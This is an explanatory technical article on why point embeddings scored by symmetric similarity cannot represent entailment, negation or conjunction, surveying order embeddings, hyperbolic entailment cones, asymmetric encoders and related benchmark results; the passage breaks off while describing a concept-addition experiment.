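# Why single-vector embeddings struggle with entailment, negation and conjunction, and what has been tried instead

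## What a point embedding stores and what logic asks of it

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes for a word, sentence, image or other item, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Because every list has the same length, its numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. A model that gives each item exactly one list produces point embeddings. These are used mainly for search. When the AI company Mistral released a model for images, video and text in November 2026, it wrote that finding, classifying and de-duplicating media are all a matter of looking up the nearest points.

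Nearness is a looser relation than the ones logic deals with. A page about hotel pools is close in subject to a search for hotels without a swimming pool, but the person searching does not want it. Logical relations, such as one statement following from another or ruling it out, either hold or fail.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. With two numbers one can draw it as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Their dot product multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. By Pythagoras, each arrow has length 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

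cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is about 16 degrees here. It equals 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle (a and (−4, 3), for example) and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. It doesn't depend on order either, so cos(a, b) equals cos(b, a).

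Real models use hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current model, from Google. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, first computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that also reflects the surrounding tokens. The model then averages these vectors, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the result to length one, which makes the dot product of two embeddings equal to their cosine. A single word and a document of several thousand tokens both become 768 numbers.

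### How models learn the vectors

The older method starts from the contexts in which an expression occurs, which give information about its meaning. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020), a survey, traces this idea to the linguists Harris and Firth in the 1950s. The simplest version is a vector of counts, with one coordinate for each possible neighbouring word. "Dog" and "puppy" both occur near "leash" and "bark", so their vectors point in similar directions. Word embeddings later stored such information in fewer coordinates, and contextual models then gave a word a different vector in each sentence.

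Current encoders for search mostly rely on contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of non-matching pairs apart. The best-known example is CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts. At each training step, one encoder turns N images into vectors and another encodes their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarities of the N real pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion wrong pairings.

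For one item q with its match p⁺, the quantity that training reduces (the loss) is

−log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the match and all the non-matches, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. With τ at 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the loss is about 0.06 if the match scores 0.80 and two non-matches score 0.60 and 0.10. If the nearer non-match scores 0.79 instead, the loss rises to about 0.62. Most of the loss thus comes from non-matches that score close to the match, so developers search for these "hard negatives", which NVIDIA's *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes as false examples with a high similarity to the query in meaning or wording. Its selection rule drops any candidate that scores 95% or more of the true match's score, because it may be an unlabelled correct answer.

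Recent models still use this recipe. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) reports combining contrastive learning on 51 million query-target pairs with distillation, in which a model learns to copy the outputs of a stronger one. EmbeddingGemma 2 also uses both.

This loss depends only on the cosines between vectors and on a list of which pairs match. A photograph matches its caption and a question matches its answer, but neither relation is entailment. Even when one item in a pair does entail the other, the loss doesn't record which entails which. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which compares embeddings of instructions for language models, trained its ordinary vector baseline on pairs in which one instruction entails the other, and training only pushed each pair towards a high cosine.

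### Encoding separately or reading together

CLIP is a bi-encoder, which encodes two items separately and compares only the resulting vectors. A cross-encoder processes both items together and outputs a score for the pair. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared how long each approach takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. BERT, a transformer then used as a cross-encoder, must process all 49,995,000 pairs, which takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their bi-encoder, Sentence-BERT, encodes each sentence once, which takes about five seconds in total, and computing the cosines takes another hundredth of a second. One of the training methods they used is contrastive. Given an anchor sentence, a match and a non-match, it trains the model until the match is nearer to the anchor than the non-match is by a fixed margin.

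The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, found Sentence-BERT consistently worse than the cross-encoder, though in some cases only modestly. The gap depends on how familiar the material is. On a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, Reimers and Gurevych measured how well each model's scores tracked human ratings of similarity. When all three topics appeared in training, the large cross-encoder reached a rank correlation of 76.4 (out of 100) and the large bi-encoder 75.9. When the test topic was new, the figures fell to 60.3 and 53.1. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the bi-encoder's larger drop to having to place each unfamiliar sentence correctly before any comparison, whereas the cross-encoder can compare the two sentences word by word.

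### Statements as sets of situations

Logic needs a different picture of meaning. In truth-conditional semantics, as Emerson explains it, anyone who understands a sentence knows how to evaluate whether it is true of a given situation. One can therefore model the meaning of a statement as the set of situations in which it is true. Philosophers usually speak of possible worlds, but Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, points out that for logical purposes these worlds can be bare indices, with no metaphysical commitments. The set has to include situations that are merely possible. In an example Perry cites from Bertrand Russell, "human" and "featherless biped that is not a plucked chicken" may pick out the same creatures in fact, so one can distinguish the two meanings only by considering other possible situations.

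A toy world of four situations is enough to show the logical notions at work. Each situation is a photograph of one thing:

- s1: a brown dog
- s2: a black dog
- s3: a white cat
- s4: a brown chair

Every statement about the thing in the photograph then corresponds to the set of situations in which it is true. It also corresponds to a vector with a 1 for each situation in that set and a 0 for each of the others.

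| Statement | True in | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| It is a dog | s1, s2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| It is an animal | s1, s2, s3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| It is brown | s1, s4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| It is a cat | s3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| It is a dog and it is brown | s1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| It is not a dog | s3, s4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Entailment is set inclusion. "It is a dog" entails "it is an animal" because {s1, s2} lies inside {s1, s2, s3}. The reverse fails because s3 is in the second set but not the first. Conjunction is intersection, so "a dog and brown" holds only in s1, where both parts hold. Logical negation is the complement, everything outside the original set. The University of Pavia's lecture slides on *Propositional Logic* also diagram entailment as inclusion. For several premises, they check whether the intersection of the premises' sets lies inside the conclusion's set.

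Negation is stricter than incompatibility. In *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) define two words as negations of each other only if their sets don't overlap and together cover everything, as with "able" and "unable". The sets for "turtle" and "warthog" don't overlap, but many things belong to neither, so the words are only incompatible. The same is true of "dog" and "cat" in the toy world, since the chair is neither.

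A world this small also produces accidental entailments. Everything in it that is not brown is an animal, so "it is not brown" entails "it is an animal", but adding a photograph of a white chair would break the entailment. Casavecchia, Paparella and Serrentino (2026), in *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas*, face the same problem on a larger scale. They represent logical formulas as vectors of 0s and 1s, with one coordinate for each model (a small formal world) in a chosen set, and they warn that a model outside that set could refute an entailment that the vectors show. Treating propositions as sets of worlds has another limit, though it matters little for sentences about dogs and chairs. As Perry notes, the only necessary proposition is the set of all worlds, so "7 + 5 = 12" means the same as every other mathematical truth.

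Learned embeddings do not have coordinates of this kind. Nobody assigns a situation to each of the 768 numbers in an EmbeddingGemma 2 embedding, and ordinary language has no complete list of situations to assign. Emerson describes a proposal by Copestake and Herbelot to let each coordinate record whether a logical expression is true of a thing. This would require inferring what is true from what people write, and Copestake and Herbelot offered no concrete algorithm for doing so.

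### Three senses of "capturing" logic

The claim that embeddings capture logic, or fail to, can mean at least three things:

1. A fixed score between two vectors, such as their cosine, reveals the logical relation between the two items.
2. An operation on vectors yields the vector of the compound: from "dog" and "brown" to "dog and brown", or from "dog" to "not a dog".
3. The information is present in the vectors, and a trained classifier can extract it.

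A failure in one sense need not be a failure in the others. The toy vectors contain all the information about their small world, yet cosine similarity still does badly on them. The cosine of "dog" and "animal" is 2/√6, or about 0.82, in either order, so it cannot be used to distinguish the entailment from its converse. The cosine of "dog" is 0 with both "cat" and "not a dog". Casavecchia and colleagues get entailment out of such vectors by using the sizes of the sets as well as their overlap. They divide the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which for "dog" and "animal" gives 2/2 = 1, so one set contains the other. Comparing the sizes, 2 and 3, then shows that "dog" is inside "animal". Cosine similarity loses this information because it divides out each vector's length, and for a vector of 0s and 1s the square of the length is the size of the set.

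In the second sense, the toy vectors work completely. Multiplying "dog" and "brown" coordinate by coordinate gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the correct vector for the conjunction, and subtracting each coordinate of "dog" from 1 gives (0, 0, 1, 1), the correct negation. *From Logical to Distributional Models* (2014) uses the same product for "and" on word vectors with coordinates anywhere between 0 and 1. With those vectors, the law that "dog and dog" equals "dog" fails, because a coordinate of 0.6 multiplied by itself is 0.36.

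Vectors as such can therefore carry logic. Quigley (2026), in *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics*, shows how to place formal models of meaning in vector spaces. The paper builds on earlier work in which "true" is the vector (1, 0), "false" is (0, 1), "not" is a matrix that swaps them, and "and" is a larger matrix. Even there, matrices cannot represent words such as "every" once there are two or more things to range over. Quigley also distinguishes the construction from embeddings learned from data. It does not settle whether a learned space with fewer dimensions can represent a given vocabulary exactly.

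For learned embeddings, the usual substitutes are cruder: averaging two vectors for "and", and subtracting one from the other for "not". *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) reports testing both on 600 pairs of a premise and a compound hypothesis. Averaging reached an AUC of 83% to 91% on conjunctions, while subtraction reached 49% to 69% on negations, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A trained network scored these vectors, so the test mixes the second sense with the third. The poor result on negation may also be due more to the choice of subtraction than to anything missing from the original vectors.

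The third sense is the most permissive. Emerson grants that vectors have no logical structure but says they can still be the input to a classifier that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on such labels. Their classifier receives the sentence vectors u and v and their coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v|. It has separate weights for u and v, so swapping the sentences can change its answer, and it can represent the direction of entailment, which cosine similarity cannot. However, they used cosine similarity when they later compared sentences with the model. A single model can therefore hold information in the third sense that does not show up in the first.

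Bowman and colleagues tested how much logic a classifier can recover from two point embeddings. They generated 80 random sets from a domain of seven elements, gave each set a vector of 11 numbers, and trained the vectors and classifier together on half of the 6,400 statements about how pairs of sets relate. On 2,960 other statements that follow logically from the training half, a classifier that can multiply coordinates of the two vectors was right 98.1% of the time, and a simpler network was right 84.8% of the time. They also tested both classifiers on 3,217 nouns for organisms from WordNet, a lexical database. With the full training data, both correctly identified more than 99% of relations such as "dog" to "animal". A point embedding can thus store one-way relations. But these vectors were trained on the relations themselves, so the results don't show how much of this information an embedding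 trained for search contains.

A classifier can also score well without judging whether one sentence follows from another. Emerson reports that on SNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs, a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair chose the right label 67% of the time, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. Classifiers for word pairs such as "dog" and "animal" have a similar weakness, since according to Emerson they mainly learn which words often serve as general terms. Evidence in the third sense is therefore most convincing when the experimenters also report how well the classifier does with one of the two vectors withheld.

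## Entailment: why a symmetric score cannot express a one-way relation

The simplest way to test for entailment with two embeddings is to say that x entails y whenever the cosine of their vectors is at least some threshold t. Cosine is the same in both orders, so if this rule makes "dog" entail "animal", it also makes "animal" entail "dog". Better vectors, more dimensions or longer training would not fix this, because the rule is symmetric for any vectors.

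The general proof needs only the definition of a partial order. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) lists its three properties. Everything stands in the relation to itself (reflexivity), two different things never stand in it both ways (antisymmetry), and if a stands in it to b and b to c, then a stands in it to c (transitivity). Meanings ordered by entailment have all three. Now take any score s for which s(x, y) = s(y, x), and let "x entails y" mean that s(x, y) ≥ t:

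1. Suppose x entails y. Then s(x, y) ≥ t.
2. By symmetry s(y, x) ≥ t, so y entails x.
3. By antisymmetry x = y.

The rule is therefore correct only if nothing entails anything except itself. Antisymmetry here applies to meanings, not wordings. "Brown and a dog" and "a dog and brown" entail each other, but they are true in the same situations, so they count as one meaning. The proof holds for cosine, Euclidean distance and the dot product, since all three are symmetric.

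The rule also fails to be transitive, for a different reason. Suppose "poodle", "dog" and "animal" lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the threshold is 45 degrees, a cosine of about 0.71. "Poodle" and "dog" pass because they are 30 degrees apart (cosine 0.87), as do "dog" and "animal". "Poodle" and "animal" are 60 degrees apart (cosine 0.50) and fail, so the rule accepts both steps but rejects the conclusion. Moving the three vectors closer together would fix this chain, but real chains are longer. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) counts eight steps from "cat" to "organism" in WordNet. Forcing the rule to be transitive would make matters worse, because a relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive sorts items into groups whose members all entail one another. "Poodle", "dog", "animal" and "cat" would end up in a single group.

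A symmetric score can still do well on a test where direction rarely matters. Vendrov and colleagues held out 4,000 true pairs from WordNet, such as "woman" and "person", and made false pairs by replacing one member with a random concept. Cosine similarity classified 84.2% of the pairs correctly. Random replacement usually produces an unrelated pair and rarely a true pair in reverse order, such as "person" and "woman".

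### Ordinary points with an asymmetric score

The proof assumes one symmetric score and one threshold for every pair. If either assumption is dropped, ordinary points can express a one-way relation. Suppose the threshold is 60 degrees for "animal" and 20 degrees for "dog". If the two are 30 degrees apart, "dog" falls under "animal" but "animal" does not fall under "dog". Search engines that return the ten nearest items implicitly vary the threshold by query, so "animal" can be among the ten nearest to "dog" while "dog" is not among the ten nearest to "animal".

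A more common change is to use separate encoders for the two sides. Google researchers studied this for advertising, where a search for "kid's sandals" should bring up an advertiser's keyword "sandals", while a search for "sandals" should not bring up "kid's sandals". You, Jayaram and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval*, prove that a bi-encoder can retrieve every more general term in a hierarchy if each term has one vector as a query and another as a document. In the simplest version, each document has its own coordinate. With the coordinates standing for "dog", "animal" and "cat", the document vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The query vector has a 1 for everything it should retrieve:

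- query "dog": (1, 1, 0), whose dot product with the document "animal" is 1
- query "animal": (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with the document "dog" is 0

This takes as many dimensions as there are documents. You et al. then replace the document vectors with random directions, which are nearly at right angles to one another in high dimensions. For a fixed gap between matching and non-matching scores, the number of dimensions grows only as s log m, where m is the number of documents and s is the largest number that any query should retrieve. In a regular tree, s is the number of levels. This growth rate is an upper bound, and the minimum number of dimensions is related to the sign-rank of the table of matches.

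Vector length can also supply a direction, if the score treats the two lengths differently. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, score the claim that u is a kind of v by

−(1 + α(|v| − |u|)) d(u, v)

where d is a distance and α sets the weight of length. The score falls if v is the longer vector, because their training leaves general terms nearer the origin. For one test they set α to 1,000. With u of length 0.8, v of length 0.5 and a distance of 1 between them, "u is a kind of v" scores 299 and the reverse scores −301. At that setting the sign depends almost entirely on which vector is longer, and among terms clearly shorter than u a more distant one even scores higher. The formula can thus tell which of two related words is the more general, but it is poor evidence that they are related at all.

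The third way is to train a classifier that receives both vectors, as Sentence-BERT does. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* reports that, on SNLI, classifiers given only the two sentence vectors separated entailment from everything else with 90.2% accuracy for a small encoder and 90.7% for a larger one. Adding the difference between the premise and hypothesis vectors, p − h, raised accuracy to 91.0% and 91.7%.

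The proof therefore applies to the score, not to points themselves. But none of these repairs makes the relation transitive. Google's construction works for any assignment of documents to queries, including one where "poodle" retrieves "dog" and "dog" retrieves "animal" but "poodle" does not retrieve "animal". A length rule doesn't exclude this either. If vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees have lengths 3, 2 and 1, each step leads to a shorter vector within 45 degrees, but the first and last vectors are 60 degrees apart, so that pair fails. Classifiers have to learn transitivity from examples. Bowman and colleagues trained two on artificial sets, and even the better one gave answers that contradicted the logic of its training data in about one case in fifty.

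Trained bi-encoders show the same gap on a larger scale. You et al. trained 64-dimensional query and document vectors for 82,115 WordNet noun entries on ten million sampled pairs, which ranged from a noun with itself to a noun with a term eight steps above it. The model found 93.9% of the terms one step up, 60.2% of those four steps up and 19.4% of those eight steps up. Including more distant pairs from the start reduced recall of a noun's own entry from 100% to below 3%. Training on the ordinary sample first and then fine-tuning mainly on distant pairs raised recall at eight steps to 75.7%, and overall recall from 71.4% to 92.3%. With only 16 dimensions, the same method reached 32.0% at eight steps. On artificial trees, training succeeded once the vectors had enough dimensions, so the shortfall is a matter of size and training. Still, the remedy was to train on more distant pairs, since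 nothing in the model's score allowed it to infer them from the near ones.

### Comparing what is known

Other methods build the order into the comparison itself. Henderson and Popa (2016), in *A Vector Space for Distributional Semantics for Entailment*, start from the idea that entailment depends on what is known and unknown. Each coordinate stands for something one might know about a thing, with 1 for known and 0 for unknown. Then y entails x exactly when everything known in x is also known in y:

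y ⇒ x has the value Π (1 − (1 − yₖ) xₖ)

The product runs over all coordinates k and is 0 if any feature is known in x but unknown in y. Suppose the features are "is alive" and "barks", with "dog" as (1, 1) and "animal" as (1, 0). From "dog" to "animal", both factors are 1, so the product is 1. From "animal" to "dog", the second factor is 1 − (1 − 0) × 1 = 0. More 1s mean a more specific concept here, but a more general one in a vector of situations. A 0 means "unknown" rather than "false", so "does not bark" needs its own coordinate.

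For real words, the 1s and 0s become probabilities. If a feature is known with probability 0.9 in y and 0.8 in x, its factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 from y to x, and 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 from x to y. Henderson and Popa took existing vectors from Word2Vec, a widely used word-embedding program, and treated each coordinate as evidence about a feature. A large positive number means "known to be true", a large negative one means "known to be false", and a number near zero leaves a good chance of "unknown". A coordinate of 0 gives 27% to "known to be true", 27% to "known to be false" and 46% to "unknown".

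They tested this on about 1,640 noun pairs, half of them true pairs such as "dog" and "animal". The false half included some true pairs in reverse order, so direction mattered. The dot product separated true pairs from false ones with 56.3% accuracy. It identified the more general noun in a true pair with 50% accuracy, which is chance, as the proof implies. The known/unknown comparison scored 64.5% and 68.8% on these two tasks, using the same Word2Vec vectors without further training. After they trained a linear map on other words, the same kind of comparison scored 80.1% and 90.0%. Much of the information about direction was therefore already in the Word2Vec vectors, but the dot product could not capture it. The direction task is the easier one because every pair in it is known to be related, so a method only has to judge how general each noun is.

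### Order embeddings

Order embeddings, which Vendrov and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, make the same kind of comparison with amounts in place of probabilities. All coordinates are zero or positive, and x counts as a special case of y if it is at least as large in every coordinate:

x ⪯ y if and only if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i

The origin is the most general concept. If "animal" is at (1, 1), "dog" at (2, 3) and "cat" at (3, 1), then "dog" and "cat" both fall under "animal", and neither falls under the other. The order is transitive and antisymmetric because "at least as large" has both properties for numbers. These properties hold for all points, including those of words that training never paired.

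Training needs a measure of how badly a pair violates the order:

E(x, y) = |max(0, y − x)|²

The maximum applies to each coordinate separately. For "dog" under "animal", no coordinate of "animal" exceeds that of "dog", so E = 0. For "animal" under "dog", the excess is (1, 2), so E = 1² + 2² = 5. The loss is the sum of E over the true pairs plus max(0, α − E) for each false pair, which is zero once E reaches the margin α. Without false pairs, the model could reach zero loss by placing every concept at the same point.

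On the WordNet test where cosine similarity reached 84.2%, order embeddings with 50 dimensions reached 90.6%. A more flexible asymmetric score, with a trained matrix between the two vectors, reached 86.3%. Vendrov and colleagues also ran a baseline without any learning, which accepts a pair if a chain of known pairs links its members. It reached 88.2%, and only order embeddings beat it among the methods they compared. On SNLI, with "contradiction" and "neutral" merged into one class, order embeddings reached 88.6% and the symmetric version 79.3%.

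They also ranked images by how well they matched a caption, treating the caption as a more general description of its image. Among 1,000 images, the right one came first for 37.9% of captions, against 36.3% with cosine similarity. When they reversed the order, treating the image as more general than its caption, the figure fell to 12.3%. The benefit over cosine similarity was larger for pairs of captions of very different lengths, where the average rank of the right image improved from 9.7 to 6.4. A short caption such as "a kid is wearing headphone while on a laptop" can fit an image without resembling a full description of it.

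The SNLI and caption results are not evidence for a true partial order, though. In both experiments the researchers scaled every vector to length one, and they note that no two such vectors can be exactly ordered, because if x is at least as large as y in every coordinate and both have the same length, they must be the same vector. The improvement came from a penalty that treats the two sides differently. The same scaling is standard in current search models such as EmbeddingGemma 2, so their vectors cannot be ordered this way either.

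Even without the scaling, transitivity is guaranteed only for pairs that fit the order exactly, with E = 0. In practice, a classifier accepts any pair whose E is at or below a threshold chosen on separate data. Suppose three points lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3. Placing the first under the second gives E = 1, as does placing the second under the third, but placing the first under the third gives E = 4. With a threshold of 1, the classifier accepts the first two pairs but rejects the third, just as with the three angles.

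Order embeddings also have trouble keeping categories apart, because any two category regions overlap. The region for dogs contains every point with coordinates of at least (2, 3), and the region for cats contains every point with coordinates of at least (3, 1), so both contain (3, 3). Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Shadow Cones* that order embeddings cannot model categories with no common members, such as "canine" and "feline".

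### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

A hierarchy of concepts is roughly a tree, and the number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. If the root has three children and every other node has two, the tenth level has 1,536 nodes. If each level is placed one unit farther from the root on a flat plane, the tenth level lies on a circle with a circumference of about 63, so its nodes are crowded together. Each further level doubles the number of nodes but adds only about 6 to the circumference. In hyperbolic space, which is curved so that the available room grows exponentially with distance, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh r, or about 69,000 at radius 10. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) cites proofs that two hyperbolic dimensions can hold any tree with arbitrarily little distortion of its distances,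 while flat space cannot do so even with unlimited dimensions.

Nickel and Kiela work with the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space that contains all points at a distance of less than 1 from the centre. The distance between two of them is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

Moving outwards from radius 0 to 0.1 covers a hyperbolic distance of 0.20, while moving from 0.89 to 0.99 covers about 2.45. A tree's root can therefore be at the centre, close to everything, with its many leaves near the edge, far from one another.

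However, this distance is also symmetric, as Nickel and Kiela point out, so curvature alone cannot represent direction. Their embeddings get direction from the length-based score above. Curved space reduces the number of dimensions needed, but by less than the original experiments suggested. For each noun, Nickel and Kiela ranked its true superordinates against all the nouns that are not its superordinates, and scored the ranking by mean average precision, which is 100 if every true answer comes first. With 100 dimensions, they reported 85.7 for hyperbolic vectors and 16.2 for flat ones.

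Bansal and Benton of Bloomberg repeated this with the released code in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (2021). Flat vectors scored 91.7 and hyperbolic ones 89.2. They suspect that the original flat vectors could not grow beyond length 1, a limit that the Poincaré ball needs and flat space does not. Imposing this limit in their own runs reduced the flat score to 11.2. In five dimensions, hyperbolic vectors did have an advantage, scoring 85.6 against 2.7 for flat ones. Current text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so they have less to gain from hyperbolic space. The flat score of 91.7 does not contradict the proof, because each noun has its own ranking and one threshold does not have to work for every noun.

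### Cones that nest

To obtain a real order in hyperbolic space, Ganea and colleagues attach a cone to each point. The cone starts at the point and opens away from the centre of the ball, and everything inside the cone of "animal" counts as a kind of animal. For this to be transitive the cones have to nest: if "dog" lies in the cone of "animal", then the whole cone of "dog" must lie in it too. The widest cones that meet this condition, along with some requirements of symmetry and smoothness, have the half-angle

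ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − |x|²) / |x|)

where K is a constant. With K = 0.1, a general concept at length 0.2 has a half-angle of about 29 degrees and a specific one at length 0.9 about 1.2 degrees. To test whether y is a kind of x, one takes the angle at x between the outward direction and the shortest path to y, and checks that it is no larger than ψ(x). The penalty for a true pair that fails is the excess angle. Two cones that point in different directions need not meet, so "canine" and "feline" can stay separate.

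The formula has no value very near the centre, where the sine would have to exceed 1, and this leaves a hole. Yu and colleagues explain the hole by treating each cone as the shadow that an object casts, so that one concept falls under another if its shadow lies within the other's. The cones of Ganea and colleagues correspond to a ball-shaped lamp at the centre, and the hole is the inside of the lamp. In one of the new versions, the light comes from infinitely far away, which removes the hole and gives all cones the same angle. The penalty also changes from the excess angle to the distance between a point and the cone.

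### The WordNet link-prediction comparison

Researchers usually test these methods on completing a hierarchy. Ganea and colleagues use WordNet's roughly 661,000 direct and indirect relations between nouns, and call "basic" the smallest set from which all the others follow by transitivity. The training data always include every basic relation, plus between 0% and 50% of the others. The test set consists of withheld non-basic relations, each with ten false ones made by replacing one of the two nouns at random. The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs that are accepted. A method that accepted every pair would score about 17 out of 100.

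*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* gives these results for vectors with ten dimensions:

| Method | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 29.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| Poincaré embeddings | 29.0 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Hyperbolic entailment cones | 32.4 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
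| Shadow cones | 52.2 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 |

The first column is the most direct test of transitivity. Every true test pair follows from the training pairs, so a short program that traces chains of relations would score 100. Shadow cones score 52.2, and the best method in the comparison, which represents nouns as subspaces, scores 53.4. Nested cones and coordinate-wise order guarantee the indirect relation only if training has fitted every link of the chain exactly, and they don't stop unrelated nouns from landing in the same cone by accident. All the methods improve sharply once training includes a tenth of the indirect relations. This resembles the Google result, where a bi-encoder found distant terms after training on distant pairs.

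The figures in the row for ordinary vectors are identical to those of Ganea and colleagues, who scored their flat vectors with Nickel and Kiela's length-based formula because a symmetric distance would not have been usable. The row therefore does not show what a symmetric score can do. With the formula, ordinary vectors beat order embeddings at 10% and fall behind at 50%. Because the false pairs are random, the test is also a weak measure of how well any of the methods captures direction.

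Small differences between the rows mean little, because Ganea and colleagues reported 85.9 for hyperbolic cones at 10%, while Yu and colleagues got 82.9 when they reran the method. The gain of cones over ordinary vectors also doesn't come from curvature alone. Ganea and colleagues' cones in flat space scored 81.5 at 10% and 81.6 at 50%, where hyperbolic cones reached 94.4. But flat cones did as well as hyperbolic ones when training started from Poincaré embeddings, so part of the advantage may come from the starting positions. Shadow cones changed both the training loss and the geometry, so the two effects can't be separated using the table.

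### Encoders for text outside the hierarchy

All the methods in the table learn one embedding per noun, so they have none for a phrase that was not in the hierarchy. An encoder built on a language model can compute one for any text. He, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrain transformer encoders so that their outputs lie in a Poincaré ball whose curvature depends on the number of dimensions. One part of the loss groups related items, and another, "centripetal" part acts on their distance from the centre. The retrained encoders did better than the original language models, conventionally fine-tuned ones and several hyperbolic embeddings at inferring indirect relations, predicting new ones and transferring to other hierarchies. The model still has to learn the order, so it can fail on a new phrase even where the geometry would allow the right answer.

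Large-scale search is a further obstacle. You et al. set aside hyperbolic and region embeddings for retrieval because these methods lack an efficient nearest-neighbour search, and kept the dot product with two encoders. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* reports that comparing a ten-dimensional Poincaré embedding with each of 155,070 image captions takes 3.6 milliseconds per query. If the time grows in proportion to the collection, each query over 100 million captions would take more than two seconds.

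## Do embeddings add up meanings like a bag of words?

A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same representation. The claim that embeddings behave like this can mean that the vector of a whole text is close to the sum of the vectors of its parts, that reordering the words barely changes the vector, or that reordering changes the vector but not the similarity score.

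An embedding can be a sum of its word vectors and still reflect word order. Let "boat" be (1, 0) and "house" be (0, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1) for both "boat house" and "house boat". *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) also tests a weighted sum, αu + βv, on two-word compounds. If the first word has weight 0.4 and the second 0.6, "boat house" becomes (0.4, 0.6) and "house boat" becomes (0.6, 0.4), so the two orders give different vectors. A score computed from these vectors can still lose the order, since both have a dot product of 1 with (1, 1).

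### Why word vectors add

Researchers were adding word vectors before today's embeddings existed. According to *Aligning Packed Dependency Trees* (2016), Mitchell and Lapata found in 2008 and 2010 that simply adding or multiplying word vectors predicted human judgements of similarity between short phrases at least as well as more complex formulas did. Addition then became famous through Word2Vec, whose vectors seemed to solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen".

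Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, explain why such vectors add. Their skip-gram method trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. It gives a neighbouring word with vector c a probability proportional to exp(w · c), where w is the vector of the word in the middle. For two words a and b,

exp((a + b) · c) = exp(a · c) × exp(b · c)

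so adding the vectors multiplies the two sets of probabilities, apart from rescaling. Suppose "Russian" predicts "Moscow", "Volga" and "Thames" with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and "river" predicts them with 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The products are 0.060, 0.135 and 0.045, which rescale to 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19. "Volga" wins because both words make it likely. In the real vectors, "Russian" plus "river" comes close to "Volga River". Mikolov and colleagues compare the product to AND, though it combines predictions about neighbouring words, which is not the same as combining the conditions under which two statements are true.

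The explanation depends on how the vectors were trained. In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (2017), Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney add that exact addition would also require words to be equally frequent, whereas real vocabularies have a few very common words and many rare ones. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025), Guo, Xue and colleagues cite Church's 2017 argument that the published analogies were often cherry-picked. They also point to phrases such as "hot dog" and "give up", whose meanings can't be obtained by adding the literal meanings of their words.

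### Adding concepts in sentence embeddings

Guo and colleagues tested whether adding up concept vectors can predict the embeddings of whole sentences. They took 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, such as a search for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark. Each request was labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location, theatre name and genre, and the labels occurred in 90 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the embeddings of its sentences. They then left one combination out, worked out a vector for each concept from the other 89, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to predict its average. As a baseline, they repeated this with the labels shuffled.

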